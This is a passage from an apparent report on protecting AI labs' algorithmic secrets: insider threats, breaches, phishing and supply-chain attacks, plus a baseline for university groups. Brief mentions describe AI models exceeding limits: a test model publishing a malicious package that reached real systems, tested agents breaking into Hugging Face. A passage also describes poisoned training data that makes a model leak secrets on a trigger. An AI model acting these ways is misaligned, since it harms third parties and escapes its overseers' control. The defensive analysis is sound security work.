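Some of the insights RAND's definition covers improve training itself. The best-known example is the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Others improve a model after its main training. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns from their preferences. A third group makes a finished model cheaper to run or improves its answers.

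Such methods reduce the computing power a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing power for the same result, which matters a great deal to a country that can't buy enough chips.

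However, the estimate doesn't give the value of any one lab's secrets. It includes published methods as well as secret ones, and a rival may discover some of the secret ones independently. According to RAND, some advantages last only weeks.

Stolen weights and stolen methods are also useful to different thieves. A thief can run a stolen model at once, but needs chips, data and good engineers to use a stolen training method, which can then improve every later model. A rival that had learned about reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it would have gained no new model, but could have made all its own models more useful. An amateur could do little with most stolen methods except sell them. The exception is a cheap technique for improving a finished model, which a small team could apply to an open-weight model.

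### Why insights are harder to protect than weights

Limits on outgoing data are one of the better defences for weights, but they do almost nothing to protect ideas. A 2,000-word description of a method takes up about 12 kilobytes. Under RAND's strict SL4 limit, copying out a 1-terabyte model would take 20 years, but sending out that description would take about eight seconds.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relationship between how valuable an insight is and how complicated it is, so complexity does not reliably protect the most valuable insights from theft. The central idea of the transformer, for example, is short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. An employee can also reveal in a sentence which experiments failed, which saves a rival the time of repeating them.

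Keeping weights on servers also protects them from most attacks on laptops. But researchers have to write code, read each other's results and argue about them, so their ideas end up on many laptops, whiteboards and screens. Outsiders can even infer some ideas from the finished product. Once a company sells a model that works through a problem before answering, its competitors know that the approach is worth trying.

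RAND's 2026 list has 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as its list for weights. The authors carried over 38 of them and added six:

- **Elicitation.** Someone steers a friendly conversation so that an employee gives away a secret without noticing.
- **Former employees.** People who leave take their knowledge with them, and may not realise that some of it is secret.
- **Surveillance from outside.** A spy photographs a screen through a window or uses a long-range microphone.
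- **Surveillance from inside.** Someone hides a recorder in a room where researchers meet.
- **Shoulder surfing.** A person on a train or at a conference reads an employee's screen.
- **Poisoned training data.** An attacker plants data that teaches a model to copy secrets to a less secure place when it meets a trigger.

The figure of 44 is rough, because the boundaries between vectors are loose. Hidden recorders are listed as a new vector, for example, but the older category of eavesdropping also includes planted microphones. Five of the six additions bypass the computer network and depend on people talking, leaving or being watched.

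The authors also warn about AI tools inside the lab. For example, a coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may suggest a passage from a secret project to an employee who has no permission to see that project's code.

RAND consulted twenty experts on how feasible each attack was, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. The experts regarded human intelligence, meaning attacks through people, as the most serious category. They thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and compromised open-source software, because these attacks rely more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

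This is informed opinion from a small group. Three of the twenty panel members specialised in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research, so the panel was better placed to judge how spies work than how much a rival would gain from a partly remembered method. The paper does not estimate how much damage the theft of a particular insight would do.

### Five levels for insights

RAND's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, follow the same scheme as its levels for weights. Each insight level assumes that the lab already protects its models to a suitable standard. A lab can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

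| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions for insights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Test versions of models kept off the public internet, software that detects intrusions, confidentiality agreements that name insights |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Sensitive research shared only with the teams that need it, encrypted laptops, approved browser extensions only, security training, a fixed procedure for departures, protection for whistleblowers |
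| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with lists of members, labels on sensitive documents, no personal devices or USB sticks for research, software that flags unusual behaviour, screening of new employees |
| ISL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Two people needed to open the most sensitive material, networks cut off from the internet, soundproof rooms, rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships |
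| ISL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Government-style clearance, nobody in more than one top compartment, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Compartments give insights much of the protection that a central store gives weights. A compartment is a body of secret work with its own list of people who may see it. At ISL2 this is just a habit of telling colleagues only what they need to know. At ISL3 the lab writes down the compartments and its computers enforce them. By ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption, so a planted employee who gets into one can't read the others.

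Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartments the central principle of insight security, and the experts broadly agreed. But researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, and ISL5 would prevent this by barring anyone from belonging to two top compartments. The lower levels are much less disruptive. RAND considers ISL1 and ISL2 ordinary good practice, and compares ISL3 to what security-conscious defence contractors already do.

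The experts disagreed about the upper levels. Those from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while those from intelligence mostly thought them essential against states. Both groups largely accepted that strict measures would reduce productivity and that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether a given lab's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

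### Malicious, pressured and careless insiders

A malicious insider takes something on purpose, for money, a better job or a cause. Prosecutors said Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, gave Saudi Arabia private information about the kingdom's critics in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A court sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

A pressured insider helps an attacker unwillingly. A foreign service may threaten his family, or it may trick him into doing something it can use against him. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a recruiter can ask for a small favour that seems harmless, then reveal that it was a crime and threaten to report the employee unless he does more. He may have passed every background check, because there was nothing to find when he was hired.

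A careless insider helps an attacker without knowing it. Suppose a stranger at a conference dinner says his training runs keep failing at a certain size and asks whether others have had the same trouble. A researcher who explains how her team solved it may have given away months of work. RAND considers AI researchers especially vulnerable to this approach because their field developed around open discussion, and they may not know which details their employer regards as secret.

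These differences affect which defences help. The threat of prosecution may deter a thief, but it gives someone who is being blackmailed another reason to hide what has happened. That person needs a way to report the approach early without losing their job. The researcher at dinner needs to know which parts of their work they can discuss.

Insiders can also sabotage work, for example by changing code or a running experiment. RAND's 2026 report deals only with theft. Some controls help against both, but a ban on USB sticks doesn't stop employees from altering training code they are allowed to edit.

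### The cases on record

The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He uploaded more than 1,000 files on Google's chips and on the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During this time a Chinese startup offered him about $14,800 a month, and he later founded his own company in China.

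Ding had permission to use the files, so the uploads looked much like ordinary work. BakerHostetler's *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the case, credits Google with noticing and reporting unusual activity. But the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) gives a less flattering account, based on the indictment. Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company, and then checked its surveillance footage. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern had used Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China. By the time Google worked this out, the uploads had been over for almost eight months.

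On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, but many out-of-date accounts still describe him as a convicted spy for China. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The United States has since sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

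The Ding case is strong evidence that an employee can copy secrets for a year without anyone stopping him. It is weaker evidence that ideas leak through what people remember, because Ding took documents. Much of the material in those documents was about hardware, which RAND's definition of algorithmic insights excludes.

In a more recent case, which no court has decided, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, appeared in court on 13 October 2026 charged with using a device to intercept conversations. According to the complaint quoted in Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026), staff had found a recorder around 30 September, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a television in an executive conference room. Cameras had shown Alfozan near the room many times, though he was not authorised to attend meetings there. The complaint also alleges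 that he asked a workplace AI tool where executives met.

In November prosecutors said Alfozan had more than 160 hours of recordings on his laptop, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report. The prosecutors also said he had been in contact with the Saudi communications minister.

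Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers call him an overly curious tinkerer and stress that he is charged with illegal recording, not with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign power. They say prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of either, but prosecutors say the investigation isn't over, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which cites CNBC. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reports that a trial is expected in January.

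OpenAI has said it found no sign that anyone took source code, weights or customer data, according to Dnews' *Υπάλληλος της ΑΙ κατηγορείται ότι «φύτεψε» συσκευή καταγραφής σε αίθουσα συνεδριάσεων*, which relays the BBC's reporting. That is limited comfort to people worried about ideas leaking, since executives discussed unpublished research and product plans in the room. If the prosecutors are right, a thumb-sized device recorded weeks of these discussions. But recordings on one man's laptop wouldn't show that anyone else had heard them.

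In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he downloaded confidential material about its Grok models before moving to a competitor. SC Media's *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk* reports a further allegation that he deleted logs to hide what he had done. These are claims in a civil suit, and xAI has an interest in discouraging other engineers from leaving for rivals.

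The clearest public case of sabotage comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for deliberately interfering with model training in a research project. It said that the interference had not affected its commercial models and that reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. An intern presumably has few privileges, so the case suggests that even junior staff can do expensive damage when they share training systems with colleagues.

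None of these cases is simply about someone who talked too much, but such leaks aren't necessarily rare. An upload leaves a record and a recorder hidden in a television can be found, whereas a conversation at a party leaves nothing for a prosecutor to use. The known cases therefore can neither confirm nor refute the experts' judgement that talk is among the greatest dangers.

### When everyone inside can read everything

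An outsider broke into OpenAI in 2023, but open habits inside the company made the break-in more useful to him. Reuters reported in November 2026, in an article carried by NDTV, that the intruder took details about GPT-4, then the company's most advanced model. OpenAI said he had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If both accounts are right, staff had been discussing GPT-4 in channels that any employee, or anyone with an employee's password, could read.

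Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, had written an internal memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, and he shared the memo with some board members after the break-in.

Reuters also reported, citing five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, that the company kept most of its code in a single repository and that anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

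OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains only part of its code and doesn't include the weights or critical details of its models. It has also restricted access to sensitive research, and in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources.

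Those sources are anonymous and the company's statements are hard to check from outside, but the concern has some independent support. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used a model from Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They said those accounts gave them access to some internal systems, including the shared repository. If a lab gives all its employees the same access, anyone who steals one employee's account gets that access too.

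Anthropic has had a similar dispute with another security startup, Cathedral Systems, which said in late October that it had reached Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic gave a more modest account, saying the data included some business contacts and basic account records.

### What labs teach their staff

OpenAI has used a spying scenario in its staff training, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished in October 2026. In the scenario, a spy with a child befriends a parent who works for OpenAI at a playground in San Francisco. The two meet regularly, and the spy asks about the parent's job.

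The company warns employees that competitors and states may offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them. In one of its stories, a foreign service sent a blonde woman with champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia. When he turned her away, the service sent a redhead and then a young man. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings about outsiders.

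OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, because it shows they are worth talking to, and to use screen filters on public transport. It also tells them to wipe whiteboards after meetings in case someone has recruited the cleaners or kitchen staff, and sends frequent reminders on Slack.

The advice fits RAND's list of attack methods well, including elicitation, seduction and shoulder surfing. RAND cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers saw sensitive information in 91% of attempts, and needed less than 15 minutes in about half of all attempts. A screen filter is a cheap defence against shoulder surfing.

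Still, this training would not have stopped Ding, who took files without a stranger asking for them. Warning staff about spies at playgrounds also does not stop a colleague from spying in a conference room. It is uncertain whether such training changes how people behave, so a lab also needs defences that work when an employee is distracted, dishonest or afraid.

### Controls that don't depend on vigilance

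The simplest control is to give people access only to what they need. A lab lists its sensitive projects, decides which roles require access to each one and blocks everyone else. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also make powerful permissions temporary, so that an engineer who needs to repair a system gets access only for the repair. Internal AI tools should have the same access limits as the person using them. Otherwise an employee who can't open a document could get its contents by asking the AI tool.

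Limiting how many people know a secret can make a leak much less likely. Suppose each person who knows it has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them leaks it that year is about 63% if 1,000 people know it and about 5% if 50 do. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but telling fewer people reduces the risk whether leaks come from greed, blackmail or drunkenness.

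Two-person approval means that an employee who wants to copy a sensitive file or change a training program can't do so until a colleague has reviewed the request and agreed. An insider must therefore find an accomplice or fool a colleague. This is one of the better defences against sabotage, because the approver can compare the new code with the old before it runs. It works poorly if approvers are busy and approve requests out of habit, so a lab has to reserve it for a small number of important actions.

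Logs can record who opened, copied or sent each file. They have to be kept on a system that the employee can't alter, or he can erase them, as xAI says its engineer did. Software can then compare a person's activity with his own past behaviour and that of colleagues in the same job. BakerHostetler's analysis suggests combining signals, such as large uploads to a personal account and an outside business that the employee has not disclosed. Ding's conduct would have matched both. For documents, a lab can also set what RAND calls a canary trap, by giving each group a slightly different false detail. If a detail turns up elsewhere, the lab knows which group it came from.

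Because few employees steal, even a very good monitoring system flags mostly innocent people. In a lab with 5,000 employees, two of whom are stealing, a system that caught both and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others in a year would give the security team 52 people to investigate, 50 of them innocent. The team therefore has to investigate discreetly and expect to find an ordinary explanation.

Finally, when someone leaves, a lab should close their accounts on the last day, replace any shared keys, collect laptops and review recent downloads. The review matters because people often take files shortly before they leave. Prosecutors said Ding moved the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he left Google. RAND puts a fixed departure procedure at ISL2, a level that a modest organisation can reach, and a student group can do most of it with a checklist.

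No procedure can remove what a departing researcher remembers. A confidentiality agreement may discourage her from repeating it, but she will use her general skills in her next job, and often even she can't clearly separate those skills from her former employer's secrets. Dividing information into compartments helps because it limits what she learns while she works there. The best argument for starting with access controls instead of surveillance is that they also reduce leaks nobody would detect.

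### Suspicion by nationality

A security team with 52 names to check and little time may be tempted to start with the foreign ones. The Wall Street Journal reports that several Trump administration officials consider AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals a national security weakness, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Ding is a Chinese national, and Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee.

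Critics of insider programmes fear that they will turn into suspicion of anyone from certain countries. China supplies much of the world's best AI talent, so a lab that drove those people away could lose more knowledge than spies would take, and earlier campaigns against espionage have already harmed scientists of Chinese descent. Nationality is also a very poor guide to who will steal secrets, since almost everyone from a suspected country is innocent and an American might sell secrets to pay a debt. The Google case is also a reason to be careful about inferring motives, because a jury accepted that Ding meant to help the Chinese government but the judge found that the evidence could not support that conclusion.

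Defenders of the programmes can answer that none of the basic controls depends on where anyone was born. BakerHostetler recommends tying access to an employee's role, time at the company and current projects, with closer oversight of engineers who work on the most valuable technology. A rule that flags large uploads to personal accounts would have caught Ding whatever his nationality, and a routine search for hidden devices finds a recorder no matter who put it there.

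That answer is convincing up to about ISL3 but weaker above that, where RAND's measures include travel restrictions, reports on personal relationships and government-style clearance. Even when such rules formally apply to everyone, they can burden people with parents or friends abroad the most. Those people may also be the easiest for a foreign intelligence service to threaten, so a lab can't ignore those ties. But the lab needs them to report threats, and employees who already feel under suspicion have good reason to keep quiet.

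## The view that ordinary weaknesses matter most, above all in universities

Few university groups could run the stricter insider controls that RAND describes, and people who put ordinary weaknesses first doubt that most groups need them. They expect a small research group to face stolen passwords, poisoned software and forgotten accounts long before it faces a spy or a state's best hackers. They make the same argument about frontier labs, because an attacker who can't get into a lab directly may get in through a supplier or partner with weaker defences.

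### Common attacks and rare ones

A criminal can send the same message to ten thousand people for almost nothing, and doesn't mind which of them falls for it. An intelligence service has a limited number of top teams and must choose where to use them. Most research groups will therefore face criminals all the time but may never interest a top team.

Capable attackers also prefer easy methods. A state that can log in with a stolen password has no reason to risk a zero-day, which the victim may discover and report. This is one reason for even an organisation that fears state attackers to fix ordinary weaknesses first.

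A rare attack can still matter more than common ones if it would do enough damage. Suppose a group has a 20% chance each year of an ordinary break-in that costs it $50,000, and a 0.1% chance of a successful state operation. The expected loss from ordinary break-ins is $10,000 a year. If the state would take something worth $200 million, the expected loss from state operations is $200,000 a year, twenty times as much. If the group owns nothing worth more than $1 million, that loss is at most $1,000 a year. These figures are invented, but by the same reasoning a frontier lab can accept that ordinary attacks are far more common and still protect its weights first, while a university group should usually defend against ordinary attacks first. Basic defences are also a better use of the university group's money, because it could not raise enough to keep out the most capable states.

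AI is making the ordinary attacker more dangerous. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman writes that AI models make old security gaps, including forgotten permissions, easier to find and exploit. Three researchers from Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI in July 2026 in less than three days, using Anthropic's Claude. One of them, Mohan Pedhapati, says in CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that the job would have taken him two to three months without Claude. The team spent under $3,000 on AI, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026).

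Pedhapati is a veteran who had already hacked Apple and Google, and his company benefits from publicity about AI-assisted hacking. As Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic’s Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI* points out, the exercise doesn't establish that Claude could breach a sophisticated company by itself. The time saved still matters for universities, because a skilled attacker who would never have spent three months on a student group might well spend three days on one.

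### Why university groups are easier to attack

At a company, the security team usually owns the laptops, installs updates and can erase a lost machine. A doctoral student often works on her own laptop, which also holds her games and browser extensions. Her university may have no right to inspect it, and her group probably won't know if its software is two years out of date.

The membership of university groups also changes quickly. If four members of a twelve-person group leave and are replaced each year, the group will have twelve former members after three years. If it forgets to close one account for every four departures, three former members will still have access. Nobody is likely to notice, because an unused account causes no trouble until an intruder finds it.

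Visitors, such as the outside researchers whom MIT AI Alignment admits, make access harder to manage. They may need it for only a few months, and if they never appear in the university's staff or student records, the routine that closes graduates' accounts won't cover them.

Responsibility for computers at a university is often split. A central office may run email, a department may run the computing cluster, and a postdoc may pay for the group's cloud account with his own card. When a laptop disappears on a Saturday, its owner has to contact all three, and the group may have no list of contacts.

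Finally, a small group has no security staff. RAND's minimum security team for a lab at SL3 would be twice the size of a twelve-person group. Universities have central security offices, but these may serve tens of thousands of people and are unlikely to know that one student holds a key to an unreleased model.

A small group does have some advantages. Everyone knows everyone else, one person can list all the accounts in an afternoon, and there is no sales software or customer database to defend. Money also doesn't guarantee good security habits. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in the article NDTV carried, that staff often modified internal research tools and that the changes did not always go through security testing. OpenAI said it now reviews these tools regularly.

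### What an attacker could gain

A group without frontier weights may still have access to a model that the public can't use. Testers sometimes receive versions with fewer restrictions, because they can't measure what a model can do if it refuses every dangerous request. Security researchers want such access too. According to CBS News, Hacktron's team hoped its work would earn it the use of an OpenAI model with weaker restrictions on hacking. A criminal could instead steal access from a tester with a weak password. The lab might be slow to notice the theft, because testers are supposed to ask the model dangerous questions.

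A researcher's contacts at a lab are also valuable to attackers. An intruder who controls her mailbox can reply to an old conversation with a friend at the lab and attach a malicious file. The message comes from the right address and refers to things they have discussed, so the friend has little reason to suspect it.

Groups that test safeguards also hold unpublished vulnerabilities. A researcher who finds a way round a model's protections normally tells the company first and publishes after it has fixed the problem. Until then, her notes explain how to carry out an attack that works. Companies pay for such findings. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes an invitation-only Anthropic programme that rewards researchers for finding universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably bypass Claude's protections.

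Computing time is useful to almost any thief, because they can mine cryptocurrency with it or sell it to someone else. If an intruder finds a group's cloud key on a Friday evening and rents 100 AI chips at $2.50 an hour each, the group will owe $15,000 by Monday morning, about 60 hours later.

Many groups have only some of these things. A student society that reads papers and experiments with public models may have only its accounts and a little computing credit to protect.

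### Phishing aimed at AI experts

In May 2024 fewer than ten people received an email from someone claiming to have trouble with an AI tool. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reports that the sender offered more details in an attached file. Opening the file could install SugarGh0st, a program that records what the victim types and lets an attacker take data from the computer.

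Proofpoint's *Security Brief* found that all the recipients seemed to be connected to one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. The attackers had chosen their targets carefully, but they used a free email account and a variant of an old, widely available program. Language traces suggested that the attackers spoke Chinese. Proofpoint thought they probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, though it could not confidently link the campaign to a particular state's objective.

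The case supports the claim that targeted espionage can rely on cheap tools. It is weaker evidence about universities, because Proofpoint names academia among the campaign's targets but describes no victim at a university. Still, academics would be easy to reach by email. Almost all the addresses targeted in the SugarGh0st campaigns appeared to be public, and researchers commonly print theirs on the first page of a paper.

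In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that the same group had posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and sent OpenAI employees malicious attachments. The company said its filters had kept the messages out of corporate inboxes. In November 2025 Harvard and Princeton each reported that an intruder had got into a database of alumni and donors after tricking someone over the phone. Neither university described an attack on AI research, but both incidents show that rich universities are still vulnerable to deception by phone.

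The best defence against stolen passwords is a device-bound credential, a login secret that works only on the device that holds it. It can be stored on a small physical key or in a laptop's security chip. When a researcher logs in, the device checks the site's address, then uses the secret to sign a one-time request. A fake site has a different address, so the device won't sign its request even if the researcher is fooled.

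This would not have stopped SugarGh0st, which attacked the computer itself. A group needs up-to-date software, filters that block files that can run programs, and a safe way to accept bug reports from strangers to protect itself against malicious attachments. A web form that accepts only plain text lets strangers report bugs without researchers having to judge every attachment.

### One account that opens others

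Account takeover doesn't always start with phishing. Hacktron's researchers began with OpenAI's public discussion forum, which runs on another company's software and lets people sign in with their OpenAI accounts. A weakness there let them into employees' ChatGPT accounts, some of which were connected to email, Slack and private code.

Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* dates the access to 25 July 2026. The researchers proposed a harmless change to OpenAI's private code to prove they had access, and say they then stopped without studying or downloading the code. OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report and paid them $6,500. It thanked them, limited what the forum's logins could do and cancelled the affected logins.

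The break-in at Anthropic also began with software from other companies. According to TechRadar, people at Cathedral Systems tried for a few days to get in and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through ordinary business software in less than 12 hours. Besides the Slack channels, Cathedral said it had reached meeting transcripts, salaries and job offers.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed what it called a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of failing to give the full account of its actions that Anthropic's programme for outside testers requires. Cathedral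 replied that it had kept its access to a minimum.

Both companies have an interest in how people see the break-in. Cathedral, which has raised $160 million, sells cyber defence to the US government, so an alarming report helps its business. Anthropic wants to reassure its customers. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post. Infobae reports that he considered them serious and thought Anthropic could have done much better.

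Infobae argues that a modern lab is two companies, one that closely guards its models and another that pays salaries and holds meetings with the same tools as any ordinary business. The two break-ins show that outsiders could reach private discussions and code without defeating the strongest defences. In Infobae's view, the defences around the models withstood both intrusions, but this overstates the evidence, since Hacktron's team stopped early and neither group is known to have tried to steal model weights.

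They are also good evidence that attackers can get into a lab through a supplier. They don't by themselves show that attackers will use university partners in the same way. The forum and the business software were connected to the labs' own accounts, whereas a university tester often has a single key that gives access to one model. The risk is greater if a lab gives its collaborators guest Slack accounts or shares folders with them.

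The researchers in the Hacktron break-in got round the login screen, so more careful employees would not have prevented it. The best defence is to limit what each account can reach. A university group can keep access to an unreleased model in a separate account connected to nothing else, so that an intruder who takes over a member's ordinary account doesn't also get the model. It can also remove old connections between applications, such as one to a calendar tool that someone tried once and forgot.

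### Poisoned software

A researcher who trains a model writes only a small part of the code she runs. She installs the rest as packages from public collections such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Each package may automatically install others, and all of them can usually read whatever she can read. To use invented odds, if a project depends on 150 packages and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of releasing a poisoned version in a given year, the project has about a 1.5% chance of being exposed to one that year. This risk grows with every package she adds.

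PyTorch users had this problem before 2025, according to RAND's report. In March 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a popular package that sends requests to different companies' language models. The poisoned versions collected passwords and cloud keys from the computers that installed them. PyPI removed them within hours. LiteLLM was an attractive target because its users often keep keys to several AI services on the same machine.

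A security exercise accidentally showed that a malicious package can reach strangers' computers. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that one of its models had created a malicious Python package during the exercise. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a third party had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected. According to Financial Express, the package went onto PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it before its removal. This was not an attack on machine-learning software, and Anthropic described the techniques in its incidents as relatively basic.

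Services where researchers share models and data carry similar risks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, one such service used by researchers around the world.

A group can reduce these risks by recording the exact version of every package it uses, with a digital fingerprint of each file. The installer then rejects any file that has changed. The group can also wait a week before accepting a new version, which would have avoided the poisoned copies of LiteLLM. But a new version sometimes fixes a dangerous flaw, so someone has to let urgent fixes through sooner. The group can run unfamiliar code in an isolated environment that holds no keys, so that if the code is malicious, there is much less for it to steal.

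### Shared clusters

Hundreds of researchers may share a university cluster, logging in to the same few machines and storing files on the same disks. An intruder with one person's login has an ordinary user's access, which is enough to read every folder that other users have left open to colleagues. The intruder may also find keys to other clusters there, because researchers often use several.

The best-known case dates from May 2020, when intruders used stolen logins to enter several academic supercomputers in Europe and, at some sites, mined cryptocurrency. ARCHER, Britain's national academic supercomputer in Edinburgh, closed to users for more than a week while its operators investigated and replaced everyone's passwords and keys. One researcher's careless habits can therefore stop the work of people at other universities.

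AI groups now want the same kind of shared machines that were broken into in 2020. Those break-ins had no particular connection to AI, but the processors AI groups use are worth more to a thief. The cluster's administrators can require device-bound logins and give every account an end date. A research group can restrict its folders to named members, keep lent keys off the cluster and check whether its monthly usage matches the work it did.

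### How much the public record supports this view

Public reports of break-ins at university AI groups and independent safety institutes appear rare. Most recent cases with a known victim involve large companies, which monitor their systems and draw the interest of journalists, and of security firms eager to test them. A student group whose cloud key is stolen may notice only an unexpectedly high bill, pay it and tell nobody. It may also have no legal duty to disclose the theft if the intruder took no personal data.

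Small groups may suffer many unreported break-ins, or attackers may mostly ignore them; the public record doesn't show which. There also appears to be no public case of an attacker using a university group to get into a frontier lab. The claim that universities are especially vulnerable rests mainly on their having many temporary members, many personal machines and little central control. These conditions are good evidence that an attack would be easy, but much weaker evidence about how often attacks happen.

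Uncertainty about a threat matters less when the defence takes little effort. A group can justify spending an afternoon closing old accounts without knowing the exact chance of an account takeover, but it would need much better evidence before it gave up open visits or stopped sharing a cluster with other departments.

### A baseline for a group of twelve

A group of twelve might have a shared cloud account, space on a university cluster, one borrowed key to an unreleased model and no security specialist. The steps below cover the four routes, starting with the quickest gains.

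| When | What the group does | Route it makes harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First day | Sets up device-bound login for email, code and cloud accounts | Phishing and account takeover |
| First day | Updates every laptop and encrypts its disk | Phishing with malicious attachments |
| First day | Moves the lent key into a password manager that only its approved users can open | Account takeover |
| First day | Sets a spending limit and an alert on the cloud account | Misuse of computing time |
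| First month | Lists everyone with access, closes old accounts and gives visitors an end date | Account takeover and misuse of the cluster |
| First month | Removes unused connections between applications | Account takeover |
| First month | Fixes package versions, and tries unfamiliar code where it can reach no keys | Supply-chain attacks |
| First month | Restricts its folders on the cluster to named people | Misuse of the cluster |
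| First month | Opens a plain-text form for reports from strangers | Phishing with malicious attachments |
| First year | Practises what it would do if someone stole a laptop or the lent key | Phishing and account takeover |
| First year | Reviews its packages and removes those it no longer needs | Supply-chain attacks |
| First year | Compares cluster and cloud records with the work its members did | Misuse of computing time |

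Each member needs two physical login keys, one for daily use and a spare kept at home. The spare matters because a group that locks a member out the night before a deadline will soon switch the protection off. For a group of 12, the keys cost $720 at $30 each. Laptops with a built-in security chip can reduce the cost.

One person should be responsible for the list of accounts, with a deputy who can act during holidays. The list needs to include services and accounts that the university doesn't manage, such as a chat workspace or a cloud account in a former member's name. It also needs contact details for the university's security office and the lab that lent the key. When someone leaves, the person in charge goes through the list with them on their last day.

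The yearly practice can take an hour. Someone announces that a laptop has disappeared from a train, and the others time themselves as they work out what it could access, sign it out of every service and ask the relevant people to replace its keys. If they can't reach anyone at the lab who can cancel the model key, they have found a problem that a checklist wouldn't reveal.

These steps won't keep out a capable state that has decided to attack the group. If a lab offers the group a copy of unreleased weights, the group should ask to use them on the lab's servers instead, and turn down the copy if the lab refuses.

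## The view that secrecy fails or costs too much

A university group that uses a model on the lab's servers, instead of taking a copy, gives up some freedom for security. Critics of secrecy think AI researchers make too many trade-offs like this, and they offer two independent arguments. Some argue that security measures achieve little, because a determined state will get in anyway and everyone else will soon have a model just as good. Others argue that restricting access harms research even when it prevents theft.

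### Whether anyone can keep out a top state

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5, its highest level of protection, was not yet possible, which is part of the case against relying on that level. Some security practitioners are more pessimistic and doubt that any measures could protect model weights in daily use for two years against a leading state's top-priority operation. The hardware has to decrypt the weights somewhere, and a patient intelligence service can target the people who built or run that hardware.

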